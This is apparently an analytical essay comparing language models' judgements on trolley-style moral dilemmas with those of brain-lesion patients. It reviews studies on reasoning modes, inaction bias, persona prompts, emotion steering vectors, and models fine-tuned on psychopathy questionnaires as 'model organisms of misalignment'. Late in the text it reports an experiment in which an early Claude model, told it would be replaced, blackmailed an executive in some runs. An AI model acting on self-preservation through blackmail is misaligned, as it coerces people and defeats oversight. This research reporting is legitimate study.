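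But o3-mini and GPT-4o differ in many ways besides reasoning. Madur's comparison is cleaner because it tested each model with its reasoning mode on and off. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each changed their verdict on one scenario in 100, and Qwen3.5 changed on nine. Some of the models reasoned very little even with the mode on. Claude, for example, averaged only 33 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per question. But Qwen averaged 2,639 and still kept its verdict on about nine scenarios in ten. More reasoning probably does not account for most of the difference between models that push and those that do not.

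### Less disagreement than among people

Models give more uniform answers than people do. Many of them accept pulling the switch every time and never accept pushing the man. A model would produce this pattern if it had learned which answer most people give and always gave it. Barabadi's results are consistent with this explanation. In all four of the study's yes-or-no scenarios from the Greene tradition, both models gave the majority human answer. They refused to push the man, keep the money in a lost wallet, lie on a CV or win a judge's favour over lunch. Between 14 and 17 per cent of people would keep the money, and 26 to 48 per cent would have the lunch.

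Kazuhiro Takemoto reported a similar result in 2024 for dilemmas about self-driving cars. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* summarises Takemoto's result as showing that models share most human preferences but are more uncompromising about them.

*Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), a Penn State University announcement, describes a study in which Hadi Hosseini's team asked several leading chatbots which of two patients should receive a kidney. The team compared the chatbots' choices with those of hundreds of people in earlier studies. The chatbots tended to base their choice on one attribute, such as a patient's drinking, while people balanced several. When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin instead of choosing, people often took it, but the chatbots almost never did.

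A language model's decisiveness is weak evidence that it judges like a vmPFC patient. The patients accepted personal harms unusually quickly, but nobody in the kidney study had to harm anyone. The patients also differed widely from one another, and a model that always refuses or always accepts does not reproduce that variation.

### The preference for inaction and the lean towards "no"

Models may also refuse to push because of omission bias, a bias toward inaction. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) is the source for this bias in the safety-training prediction. It is the published version of the preprint *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*. The first of its four studies compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o,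 Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025).

Thirteen of the dilemmas set costs and benefits against a moral rule, as in assisted suicide or reporting wrongdoing at work. The language models recommended doing nothing more often than people did, even when acting would help more people. They did so whether or not acting would break a moral rule. In the CNI model, this pattern suggests a strong preference for inaction (high I) more than a strong sensitivity to norms (high N).

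The other nine dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, as in saving water during a drought. The models were more altruistic than people in these dilemmas. One would expect people with childhood vmPFC damage to be less altruistic, because they endorse self-serving harms, although a model gives up nothing when it recommends shorter showers.

In the second study, with 474 people, the researchers reworded the dilemmas so that "yes" did not always mean acting. Most models tended to answer "no" whether it meant acting or not, so rewording a dilemma could reverse their advice. People did not show this tendency. A third study, with 491 people, found both biases again in everyday conflicts taken from Reddit. Not every model favours "no". Himmelreich found that GPT-4o-mini said "yes" to the trolley question even after rewording had swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no".

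A preference for inaction or for the word "no" could hide a resemblance to the patients. In Koenigs's scenarios a "yes" always means carrying out the act, so a model with no harm aversion might still refuse because of either bias. But neither bias alone can explain why models refuse to push yet agree almost every time to turn the trolley, since both acts require a "yes". The bias towards "no" also cannot explain the results of Singh and colleagues, who had the models pick from labelled actions in random order. Something about pushing itself, or about descriptions of pushing, must lower acceptance.

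According to Dolan, the fourth study looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. One was trained only to predict text, one was fine-tuned as a chatbot, and the third, Centaur, was fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed strong omission and yes–no biases. This is good evidence for the safety-training prediction about inaction, at least in one family of models. Maier, a co-author, attributed the biases to training models to behave in ways that companies and users consider good for a chatbot.

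Fine-tuning may also have created the gap between the switch and the footbridge, as Singh and colleagues think, but all ten of their models had already been fine-tuned, so they had no untuned version for comparison. The inheritance prediction could explain the gap equally well.

### Outcomes still count

Models do not simply avoid killing. Barabadi's study included a dilemma in four versions, built like the CNI scenarios. The respondent runs a hospital during the COVID-19 pandemic, and their son is one of the patients. In the first two versions, the respondent must decide whether to take the son off a ventilator. In the other two, they must decide whether to move him to a better hospital, which would save his life but infect nurses.

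| Version | People | ChatGPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the son off the ventilator, saving five lives | 55.5% yes | yes | yes |
| Take him off when the five patients' lives do not depend on it | mostly no | no | no |
| Move him, infecting nurses who would survive | mostly yes | yes | no |
| Move him, infecting nurses who could die | 47% yes | no | no |

ChatGPT chose the option with the better outcome in all four versions. Claude did so in three, and in the fourth it chose not to act. Both models accepted the death of the respondent's son when it would save five nurses who were strangers, although both refused to push a stranger to save five others. People found it harder to put the nurses' lives ahead of their son's.

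Four answers from each model are too few to establish a stable profile. When the same study asked for ratings on a seven-point scale, ChatGPT gave a 2 to taking an unrelated young man off a ventilator to save five patients. Claude gave it a 4, the midpoint, and most people gave it a 1. Still, the four answers are evidence against the idea that models refuse to push someone because they ignore outcomes, as van Honk's amygdala patients may have done.

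### Reasons given before and after the answer

As Haidt argued, the reasons people give for their moral judgements are not always what caused them, and the same caution applies to models. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave a range of models 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two people or groups. In one condition the models reasoned before deciding, and in the other they decided first and then explained their choice. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the reasons into 16 types that the researchers had each classed as consequentialist or deontological.

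Models tended to give deontological reasons before deciding and consequentialist reasons afterwards. The order should matter less if these reasons accurately described how the models decide, so a model that justifies a sacrifice by counting lives may have reached its answer in some other way.

The reasons labelled deontological, however, included treating people equally, obeying the law and protecting the vulnerable. None of these is the same as refusing to do harm, and in these dilemmas the car hits someone whichever option the model picks. We can learn from the result how models justify their choices, but very little about whether they are averse to causing harm.

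Models also gave more consequentialist reasons when the two groups differed in size, and this effect was larger in models that scored better on a test of general knowledge. More capable models thus seem to compare the number of lives when the groups are unequal, and otherwise to appeal to fairness.

Madur's results also suggest that a model can change the ethical theory it gives for an answer without changing its verdict. Each model had to name the theory behind its answer. When Madur turned reasoning on, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed the theory on nine scenarios in 100 and the verdict on one. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed the theory on 19 and the verdict on eight.

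Singh and colleagues instructed Command-R 7B, a small model from Cohere, to put human lives ahead of robots. In one dilemma, its answer was still to push a maintenance worker off a ledge to save four prototype robots, with the explanation that this "prioritises human life" because the robots could rescue people later. Someone who read only the explanation might have credited the model with a concern for people that was missing from its answer.

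### Groups of models accept more personal harm

The results that look most like the patients' pattern come from models that discuss dilemmas with copies of themselves. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ. On its own, each model first rated the harmful act from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Then two or three copies of the model discussed the dilemma for six rounds, tried to agree, and gave their final ratings privately.

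When the six models answered alone, their average ratings of personal harm ranged from 2.66 for GPT-4.1 to 3.56 for QwQ, all on the unacceptable side of the neutral midpoint of 4. All six rated personal harm as more acceptable in groups, although GPT-4.1 did so reliably only in groups of three. Overall, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as great in a group (β = 0.594 in log-odds). Ratings of impersonal harm did not change significantly.

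Groups of models accepted more personal harm than the same models working alone, which had been quite unwilling to accept it, but their acceptance of impersonal harm did not change. Koenigs and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared vmPFC patients with healthy people. However, human groups also accept more sacrifice than individuals do, and that shift doesn't require vmPFC damage.

One published discussion between copies of a model suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the copies may readily agree with each other. They discussed a dilemma in which a parent must hand over one child to a doctor who will kill it in an experiment, or else lose both children. The first copy rated handing over a child at 2. Each copy then praised the other's analysis and raised its rating or left it unchanged, until both reached 6. In private, one of them went up to 7. Agreeable copies could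 drift like this without losing any harm aversion, but it is less clear why they would drift only on personal dilemmas.

To find out what had changed, the researchers also gave the models the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale and scenarios from the CNI model. For each model, the table shows how agreement with the two parts of the Oxford scale changed from working alone to working in a group, and lists the CNI scenarios in which the paper describes a shift. The numbers are again changes in log-odds, and "n.s." marks those that are not significant.

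| Model | Instrumental harm | Impartial beneficence | CNI scenarios with a described shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | +3.35 | −0.27 (n.s.) | none singled out |
| GPT-4.1 | +1.67 | −1.15 | norm-breaking acts with the better outcome |
| Llama 3.3 | +1.63 | −5.36 | norm-breaking acts with the better outcome, and some choices with the worst outcome |
| Qwen2.5 | +1.43 | −0.23 (n.s.) | none singled out |
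| Qwen3 | −0.43 (n.s.) | +0.12 (n.s.) | none singled out |
| QwQ | +2.61 | −0.77 | acts that both the norm and the outcomes favour |

The paper's text and table conflict on impartial beneficence. The text reports a significant increase across all models and suggests greater impartiality as one reason for the shift. The table shows a significant fall in three models and no reliable change in the other three. If the table is right, groups became more willing to harm without becoming more concerned for everyone, which is roughly what weaker harm aversion would produce. Reversing every sign in the table would bring it closer to the text on beneficence, but it would also mean that willingness to harm fell in five of the six models, which is hard to reconcile with their higher ratings of personal harm.

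The CNI results are also hard to interpret. Across all models, ratings rose reliably only for acts that both the norm and the outcomes favour (p = 0.045). Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that groups became more sensitive to consequences (C). But under the CNI formulas, greater sensitivity to norms (N) or a weaker preference for inaction (I) would also make such acts more likely. A higher C should also have raised acceptance of norm-breaking acts with better outcomes, but across all models, that acceptance did not rise reliably.

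The results for single models are weak too. GPT-4.1 and QwQ only just reached significance, with p-values of 0.049 and 0.040, in a study that made many such comparisons. Keshmirian and colleagues also describe a positive estimate for GPT-4.1 and negative ones for QwQ and Llama 3.3 as shifts in the same utilitarian direction. They cite an earlier study of human groups, which found that only sensitivity to consequences increased, but their own data do not show whether the same is true of models.

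The language of the arguments changed along with the ratings. An automatic classifier labelled 39 per cent of the solo arguments as expressing disgust but only 19 per cent of the group arguments, and it labelled more of the group arguments as neutral. These labels do not show that the models have their own version of a weakened alarm, because the classifier detects words that people associate with disgust, not feelings. Keshmirian and colleagues also found that emotional language did not explain the shift in ratings.

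### The vmPFC checklist applied to models

The checklist below follows the profile of people with adult vmPFC damage and applies to models answering alone.

1. **Non-moral choices:** unclear. *A moral Turing test* included non-moral scenarios, but its statistical tests of acceptance compare only personal with impersonal dilemmas.

2. **Impersonal dilemmas:** a mild mismatch. The patients answered like other people. Models usually give the answer most people give, but more uniformly. They nearly always accept the switch, and ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused every minor wrong in Barabadi's everyday scenarios.

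3. **High-conflict personal dilemmas:** a mismatch for most models. They refuse to push, and in the tests by Singh and colleagues they also resisted the lifeboat and transplant sacrifices. Gemini 3 Flash and some OpenAI reasoning models are possible exceptions, but a single dilemma, the footbridge, supplies most of the evidence about them.

4. **Low-conflict personal dilemmas:** probably a match, but the evidence is indirect. These studies do not report separate results for cases such as abandoning a baby for convenience. The models' refusal of petty dishonesty and their altruism in Cheung's dilemmas suggest that they would refuse, though Command-R 7B's choice to push the worker is a warning about small models. A match here means little without a match on item 3.

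5. **Faster acceptance of personal harm:** untested. The number of reasoning tokens might serve as a rough substitute for response time, but Madur reports it only as an average for each model. A useful test would compare it between personal and impersonal dilemmas.

6. **No anticipatory skin response:** not applicable to a respondent without skin.

7. **Leniency towards failed attempts to harm:** not covered by any of these studies. All of them ask what someone should do or how acceptable a choice is. None uses stories like the one about the failed poisoner, which would avoid the bias towards inaction because the respondent only judges someone else's act.

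8. **Rejection of unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game:** not covered either. The closest evidence is the altruism that Cheung and colleagues found, but being generous does not tell us how a model would respond to someone else's meanness.

9. **Intact knowledge of norms with little empathy in daily life:** half a match. Madur's models could state the principle against using people as a means, and some applied it more strictly than people do. The other half does not apply, because a model has no daily life for relatives or clinicians to report on.

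The mismatch on high-conflict dilemmas outweighs all the partial matches, because higher acceptance on those dilemmas was the main trait that distinguished the patients. It is also evidence against the missing-feeling prediction, which implied that a model would judge the footbridge case much like the switch case.

### A closer match with other patients

Based on answers alone, the patient group most like these models is McCormick's men with hippocampal damage, who differed from healthy men only in refusing more of the high-conflict harms. Van Honk's amygdala patients fit less well because they also refused to hit the switch. The Wisconsin offenders with psychopathy fit worse still, since they accepted impersonal harm more often and showed no sign of refusing personal harm more often.

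Language models give answers like those of the hippocampal patients but reach them differently. The men seldom imagined the consequences of their choice, whereas models can describe the consequences of pushing in detail and still advise against it.

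## Experiments that add emotional cues or psychopathic traits to models

Most chatbots reject pushing the man off the footbridge, but their answers don't show whether anything inside them plays the role that emotional alarm plays in people. Researchers can learn more by changing the prompt or the model and checking whether the answers change. They have added feelings to the stories, told models to play callous characters, trained models on the questionnaire answers of an imaginary psychopath, and altered emotion-related activity inside a network. Only the last method resembles a brain lesion, and the main experiment that used it did not test sacrificial dilemmas.

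### Feelings written into the story

*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, by Mohammad Saim and Tianyu Jiang, uses 4,678 situations without a settled verdict from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-5.1 rewrote each situation twice, adding a pleasant feeling in one version and an unpleasant one in the other. For example, a person who buys a purebred puppy instead of adopting from a shelter does so "feeling joy" in one version and "feeling remorse" in the other. Seven models rated the original and both rewrites from 1 (a clear moral violation) to 7 (entirely acceptable or praiseworthy). The table gives the average change in rating from the original.

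| Respondent | Pleasant feeling added | Unpleasant feeling added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Four people | +0.20 | +0.25 |

The smallest models shifted most. In a second test, the models rated claims about what people deserve, such as expecting your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it is your anniversary (reasonable) or because you cheated on him (unreasonable). Adding a feeling made the unreasonable claims score higher than the reasonable ones in up to 20 per cent of the sets.

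Saim and Jiang conclude that people do not show these shifts, but their evidence comes from four people who rated 100 situations. Only one of the four responded as most of the models did, and unpleasant feelings changed the individual averages by between −0.26 and +0.85. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash shifted no more than these four people did on average, so the contrast with people is clear only for the smaller models.

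The added words describe the feelings of the story's narrator, not those of the model judging the story. So neither the shifts nor GPT-5.1's steadiness shows whether models have feelings. In a 2006 study that Saim and Jiang cite, Valdesolo and DeSteno put the people making the judgments in a good mood, which made them less rigid about moral rules. There is no known way to put a model in a good mood by adding two words to a narrator's story.

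A judge without any emotional response could still use the narrator's feelings as information, and the models seem to have done so. Remorse made an act more acceptable although it is unpleasant, and relief made it less acceptable although it is pleasant. Saim and Jiang suggest that remorse signals that the narrator admits the wrong, while relief hints that the narrator expected trouble. Using feelings this way is closer to cognitive empathy, which people with psychopathy often keep, than to feeling alarm. But the small models gave the narrator's feelings too much weight, which counts against the picture of a model as a calculator that ignores emotion.

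### Consequences, screams and family

Emotion makes people less willing to accept the harm in the footbridge case, but it can also lead them to favour breaking a rule, as when a victim's screams make a bystander want to help at any cost. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested how much such cues change the judgments of 22 models.

The researchers began with 302 scenarios in which one option breaks a moral rule. In one scenario, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The researchers then made up to three small changes to each scenario. They spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with members of the respondent's family.

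In the original scenarios, 19 of the 22 models usually kept to the rule. Each change made nearly all models more willing to break it, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. Averaged over the models, spelling out the benefit had the largest effect, followed by vivid suffering and then family. The researchers also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the scenarios and found the reverse order. Family shifted people's judgments by 12.2 points, vivid suffering by 10.5 and stated benefits by 8.3.

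This looks a little like a deficit of feeling, and it fits Barabadi's result, in which both chatbots put the lives of five strangers ahead of the respondent's son. But the human figures differ by less than four points and come from 20 scenarios, while the models' averages come from the whole set. The models also responded to suffering and family, and some, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, responded to these more than to stated benefits. A vivid description of suffering may also work partly by showing how bad the outcome is, which would influence even a respondent who cares only about outcomes.

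Lack of feeling can also make someone less willing to act, as with van Honk's amygdala patients, which is another problem with attributing these results to missing emotion. A person who felt nothing for the hostages would have little reason to break the rule for them, but the models in this study responded to suffering in a way we would not expect from such a person.

Agreement with people in the original scenarios also did not reliably predict whether a model changed its answers when people did. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, a small open model, gave the typical human verdict in only 35 per cent of the surveyed scenarios. But vivid suffering tended to shift its answers more in the scenarios where it shifted people's answers more (a correlation of 0.61). GPT-4o-mini gave the typical human verdict in 65 per cent of scenarios, but its shifts followed people's less closely (0.50). A model that accepts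 as much harm as a group of patients may therefore still be responding to different features of the scenarios.

### Models told to play a dark character

A persona prompt tells a model to answer as a given kind of person. One might test whether callousness leads to accepting harm by telling a model to be callous. Jiao, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *When AI “possesses” personality* with GPT-4 and ERNIE 4.0, from the Chinese company Baidu. Some prompts described a character with good traits, such as honesty and kindness, and others described one with evil traits, such as cruelty and betrayal. The language models and 370 people then answered dilemmas built for the CNI model.

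| Respondent | Sensitivity to consequences (C) | Sensitivity to norms (N) | Overall rate of acting | Utilitarian score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4, good traits | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4, evil traits | 0.20 | −0.21 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| ERNIE 4.0, good traits | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| ERNIE 4.0, evil traits | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

The team seems to have calculated the scores by subtraction, as Liu and Liao proposed, so N can fall below zero. A negative N means GPT-4's characters acted more often when a norm forbade the act than when a norm required it. Each model's row averages 208 runs covering every combination of high and low traits. Even the evil-trait row therefore includes characters whom the prompt described as low in cruelty, so the fully evil characters must have scored well below −0.21.

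For GPT-4's evil characters, N fell and C stayed the same, as one would expect if they had lost only their aversion to harm. ERNIE hardly changed. Its utilitarian score was as high as that of GPT-4's evil characters, but because its C was very high. A simple count of yes answers would not have shown this difference.

When prompted to play a cruel character, ERNIE did so on a cruelty questionnaire, scoring 4.94 out of 5, but it still judged the dilemmas much as before. A model can describe itself as cruel without judging differently, which is a good reason to distrust personality questionnaires as a guide to its moral judgement.

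GPT-4's evil characters also exaggerated the human pattern. Among the 370 people, those who scored higher on cruelty had a somewhat lower N (a correlation of −0.24). The correlation was stronger for GPT-4 (−0.61), partly because the prompts asked for extreme characters and few of the people were extreme.

A larger study led by Nuermaimaiti Wubuli, published in *Ethics & Behavior* in 2026, found the same exaggeration. It compared 404 people in China with 2,092 responses from GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek. According to *What AI Gets Wrong When It Plays a Personality*, a Beautiful Minds newsletter article by a co-author of one of the study's questionnaires, people with darker traits were less sensitive to moral norms (N), and so were models with dark personas. But the models' N fell nearly to zero, and no group of people came close to that.

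The models also gave roughly the same answers for psychopathy, narcissism (grandiosity and a need for admiration), Machiavellianism and sadism, even though the prompts explained how these dark traits differ. They seem to have used one generic bad character for all four. In the human sample, the traits associated with lower norm sensitivity were Machiavellianism and sadism.

These personas are better evidence of how people write about psychopaths than of how psychopaths judge. A model that abandons every norm when told to be a psychopath is imitating a fictional villain. Psychopathy is only weakly linked to utilitarian responses in people, so a model that accurately imitated a psychopathic person would answer most dilemmas as other people do.

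Persona prompts can also make models less utilitarian. In *Personality-based alignment of large language models and its impact on moral judgment*, Li, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used a standard six-trait model of personality. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5 chose utilitarian options less often when prompted to be high in honesty-humility, agreeableness and conscientiousness. This fits the idea that people associate decency with refusing to do harm. However, the drop could reflect either more concern for the victim or less concern for the number of people saved, and the result does not distinguish between them.

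### Training on a psychopath's answers

Fine-tuning might seem closer than a persona prompt to giving a model a trait, because it changes the model itself, while a prompt lasts only as long as the conversation. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on personality questionnaires. The "Dark Triad" is psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, and a "model organism" here is a model that researchers deliberately make misbehave so they can study it.

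The training sets were tiny. For psychopathy, the researchers took the 64 statements of a standard self-report scale and paired each with the answer that would give the highest score. They had to drop 20 of the statements for OpenAI's models because of the company's rules. They reworded some items so that half of the answers were "strongly agree" and half "strongly disagree", which should have kept the models from simply learning to agree. They trained other versions of each model on the extreme answers for narcissism, Machiavellianism, or all three traits together.

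Each model then answered congruent and incongruent dilemmas five times. Lulla's team reports how often the models accepted harm, and the process-dissociation formulas convert those rates into U (concern for outcomes) and D (harm aversion). Before the training, the models refused 77.7 per cent of congruent harms and 50.4 per cent of incongruent ones, so U is 0.777 − 0.504 = 0.27 and D is 0.504 / 0.727 = 0.69. The U and D columns below, which are not in the paper, apply the same arithmetic to the other averages. These values are rough, because D calculated from average rates can differ from the average of the models' individual D scores.

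| Training | Congruent harms accepted | Incongruent harms accepted | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.3% | 49.6% | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| All three dark traits | 44.3% | 71.9% | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Psychopathy only | 50.2% | 70.6% | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Machiavellianism only | 54.0% | 71.2% | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Narcissism only | 40.3% | 67.5% | 0.27 | 0.45 |

Training on all three traits left U (concern for outcomes) unchanged and cut D (aversion to harm) by more than 40%. These figures suggest that the models accepted more harm because they became less averse to it, not because they gave more weight to saving lives. People with more psychopathic traits show the same pattern, but much more weakly. Training on psychopathy alone also lowered U somewhat, so those models gave less weight to outcomes as well.

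D falls whether we assume that concern for outcomes comes first, which is disputed, or that harm aversion does. If harm aversion comes first, training on all three traits lowers D from 0.50 to 0.28. It also lowers U from 0.55 to 0.38, so the claim that harm aversion fell is more secure than the claim that nothing else changed.

A habit of saying yes would also lower D. If the original models had answered yes to 42 per cent of the dilemmas regardless of the story, and had answered the rest as before, they would have accepted 55 per cent of the congruent harms and 71 per cent of the incongruent ones, almost exactly as the models with Machiavellian training did. This explanation works less well for training on all three traits, where the rate of automatic yeses would have to differ, at 28 per cent on congruent dilemmas and 44 per cent on incongruent ones. Still, Lulla and colleagues concede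 that the trained models had overfitted to short answers and followed other instructions poorly, so some of the change may have little to do with morality.

Even if the whole effect is real, it does not resemble the effect of vmPFC damage in adulthood. Patients injured as adults refused every low-conflict harm, whereas the models with psychopathy training accepted half of the harms that served no greater good. The models are a little more like people injured in childhood, who also endorse harms that healthy people reject.

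The match with psychopathy in people is weaker than the paper suggests. Lulla's team also surveyed 318 people, and the participants' answers to the dilemmas did not help predict psychopathy once the analysis included empathy, age and gender. Accepting incongruent harms was associated mainly with Machiavellianism. Fine-tuning also did not isolate psychopathy. Models trained on psychopathy scored higher on Machiavellianism (3.96 out of 5) than on psychopathy (3.58), although their psychopathy scores had risen more.

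The training also probably did not remove anything. The researchers stress that the items never included instructions to endorse harm. But the psychopathy items do describe someone who has assaulted people and feels no guilt about hurting them, and a model trained on a great deal of human writing can predict how such a person would answer the footbridge dilemma. The models also had a system prompt, or standing instruction, stating that they were simulating personality profiles for research. The training may have indicated which character to play, much as a persona prompt does.

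Lulla's team favours this kind of explanation. It thinks the models had learned dark characters from human writing, and that fine-tuning on a few dozen examples was enough to activate one. Psychopathy scores were lowest before the fine-tuning and rose furthest after it, so the team speculates that safety training had suppressed the psychopathic character most. If the team is right, both human writing and safety training shape how models judge, and a model's usual refusals reflect the character its developers trained it to play.

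### Empathy scores that disagree

If models lacked feeling the way psychopathic people do, they should understand other people's emotions well but share them poorly. Several teams have tested this with questionnaires designed for people, and their results conflict.

Lulla's team gave the models a questionnaire that scores sympathy and compassion, cognitive empathy, and pleasure in other people's pain from 1 to 5, with a low score on the last scale meaning more pleasure. Before any dark training, the models averaged 4.53 for sympathy and compassion, 3.62 for cognitive empathy and 4.64 on the pleasure scale. On these answers, the models are compassionate but slightly less good at reading people, which is the opposite of the pattern in psychopathy. After psychopathy training, they reported more pleasure in other people's pain, with a score of 2.89, while cognitive empathy changed little, at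 3.84.

*Heartificial Intelligence* (Williams and Rosman, 2025) found that language models scored far below people on affective empathy but did well on cognitive empathy. On the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, which measures affective empathy from 0 to 64, GPT-4o scored 14, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 12.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 12. Psychology students averaged about 44.5, and even a group of adolescents with behaviour problems averaged 40.5. On the cognitive tests, GPT-4o correctly judged what people would feel in 80 per cent of short situations, against 71 per cent for psychology students. All three models got perfect marks on a test about white lies and double bluffs, but the comparison favours them because the best human group was a class of eight-year-olds.

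Both studies tested GPT-4o, but they reached conflicting results about its empathy. The scoring may explain some of the gap. Half of the Toronto items are worded in reverse, so a model that answered "never" to everything would score 32. Several smaller models scored exactly 0, which suggests that Williams and Rosman may have counted refusals, such as a reply that an AI has no feelings, as the least empathic answer. Lulla's team made its models reply with a number, so they could not give such disclaimers.

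A model's score on an empathy questionnaire would be hard to interpret even if it were consistent. A person can draw on memories of being moved by others, and relatives can check the answers. A model's answers come from the same training that shapes its other replies. Lulla's models went from compassionate to callous after a few dozen examples, and ERNIE's answers described it as cruel while its judgements stayed the same.

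In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) examined the internal activity of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, instead of using questionnaires. A simple classifier based on this activity identified which of ten emotions a user was describing 63.6 per cent of the time, compared with 54.6 per cent for a classifier based only on the words and 10 per cent for guessing. When the model replied, its activity matched the user's emotion only about half as closely, and the match weakened most for anger.

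The researchers call the second step affective empathy, by which they mean producing a suitable reply, not sharing a feeling. By that definition, a weaker match might even be a good sign, since someone who is furious rarely needs an angry reply. The study shows that the model's activity reflects emotion somewhat beyond the words themselves, but not that this affects any decision, because the researchers only observed the activity and never changed it.

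### Emotion-like patterns that change behaviour

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic did change it in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write stories about characters who feel each of 171 emotions, from "happy" to "brooding". They fed the stories back into the model and averaged its internal activity for each emotion. They then subtracted what all the emotions had in common, which left an "emotion vector" for each one, a pattern of activity characteristic of that emotion.

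The vectors responded to more than emotional words. In one test, a user told the model how much of the painkiller Tylenol they had taken. As the stated dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active, although the wording barely changed.

The team then steered the model by adding vectors to its internal activations, or subtracting them, as it ran. When the researchers added the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity, the model became more likely to choose that activity over others. Adding the "hostile" vector had the opposite effect. Sofroniew and colleagues call such patterns "functional emotions", meaning that the patterns influence behaviour somewhat as emotions do in people. They do not claim that the model feels anything.

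Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the research, describes an experiment in which the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. The model learns that it will soon be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of runs across a set of such scenarios. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it.

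Weakening the "nervous" vector also made blackmail more common, which is the result most relevant to the patients. Anthropic describes this as if the model had lost a hesitation, which is how the dual-process account explains the vmPFC patients' judgments. But blackmail to avoid replacement is a self-serving harm, so patients injured in childhood would be the closer comparison.

Anthropic also reports that the vectors come from the first stage of training, on human writing, and that later training changes how strongly they activate. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it strengthened patterns such as "gloomy" and "reflective" and weakened intense ones such as "exasperated". The vectors' origin in human writing supports a version of the inheritance prediction in which models learn human verdicts and may also learn some of the processes that link a frightening situation to a cautious response.

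Other researchers doubt that this machinery matters much. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated part of the work with fixed word vectors, lists of numbers that represent each word without any context. Averaging these vectors over a text was enough to identify its emotion, even after the researchers removed every text that named the emotion or used a synonym. Detecting "desperate" in a network's activity may therefore show only that certain words tend to occur together. This objection does not explain the blackmail results, in which altering the network's activity changed the model's behaviour.

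*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that fear changes what an animal attends to, how fast it decides and what it wants, whereas Claude's vectors alter its output without reorganising everything else in this way. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) concludes that the evidence concerns concepts of emotion, not complete artificial emotions. Both points seem right, but a model could have something like the alarm without a complete emotion. It would need only a pattern that becomes active when the model considers pushing someone and makes the model less likely to recommend it.

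Steering can adjust a model's moral choices from inside, but a steering vector's name is weak evidence of what it does. Sauter and Schirmer used steering to make a model respond more or less to context in their dilemmas. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, adding a direction that raised a model's approval of moral acts raised its approval in non-moral comparisons just as much, in all 14 models, so the direction affected approval in general. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) built separate vectors for deontology and utilitarianism in three models and found that one could stand in for the other.

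The "nervous" vector might likewise control something more general, such as caution or good spirits. Making the model less nervous increased blackmail, while making it calmer reduced it. This counts against the simplest version of that explanation, because both changes sound like ways of relaxing the model.

A direct test would weaken the "nervous", "afraid" or "guilty" vector while the model judges sacrificial dilemmas. If one of these vectors restrains the model the way alarm seems to restrain people, the model should accept pushing the man more often, answer the switch case as before, and still refuse to abandon a baby for convenience. Random vectors of the same strength should have no such effect. If the model accepted more harm of every kind, the steering would have made it more reckless or more agreeable. Damage to the vmPFC does not have that effect in adults.

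## Whether models and patients can be compared at all

Weakening a "nervous" or "afraid" vector and then asking a model about the footbridge dilemma would copy the method of a brain-lesion study. How much we could learn depends on what makes lesion studies in people convincing, and on whether tests designed for people work on a language model.

### What makes a lesion study convincing

*Methods matter* explains that a dissociation occurs when damage to one brain region impairs one ability but spares another. If damage to a different region does the reverse, the result is a double dissociation. This is stronger evidence because a difference in difficulty between the two tasks can't easily explain it.

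Patients with vmPFC damage accept harm in high-conflict dilemmas more often than other people do, and McCormick's patients with hippocampal damage accept it less often, so brain damage in general cannot explain either result. Both groups answer impersonal dilemmas normally.

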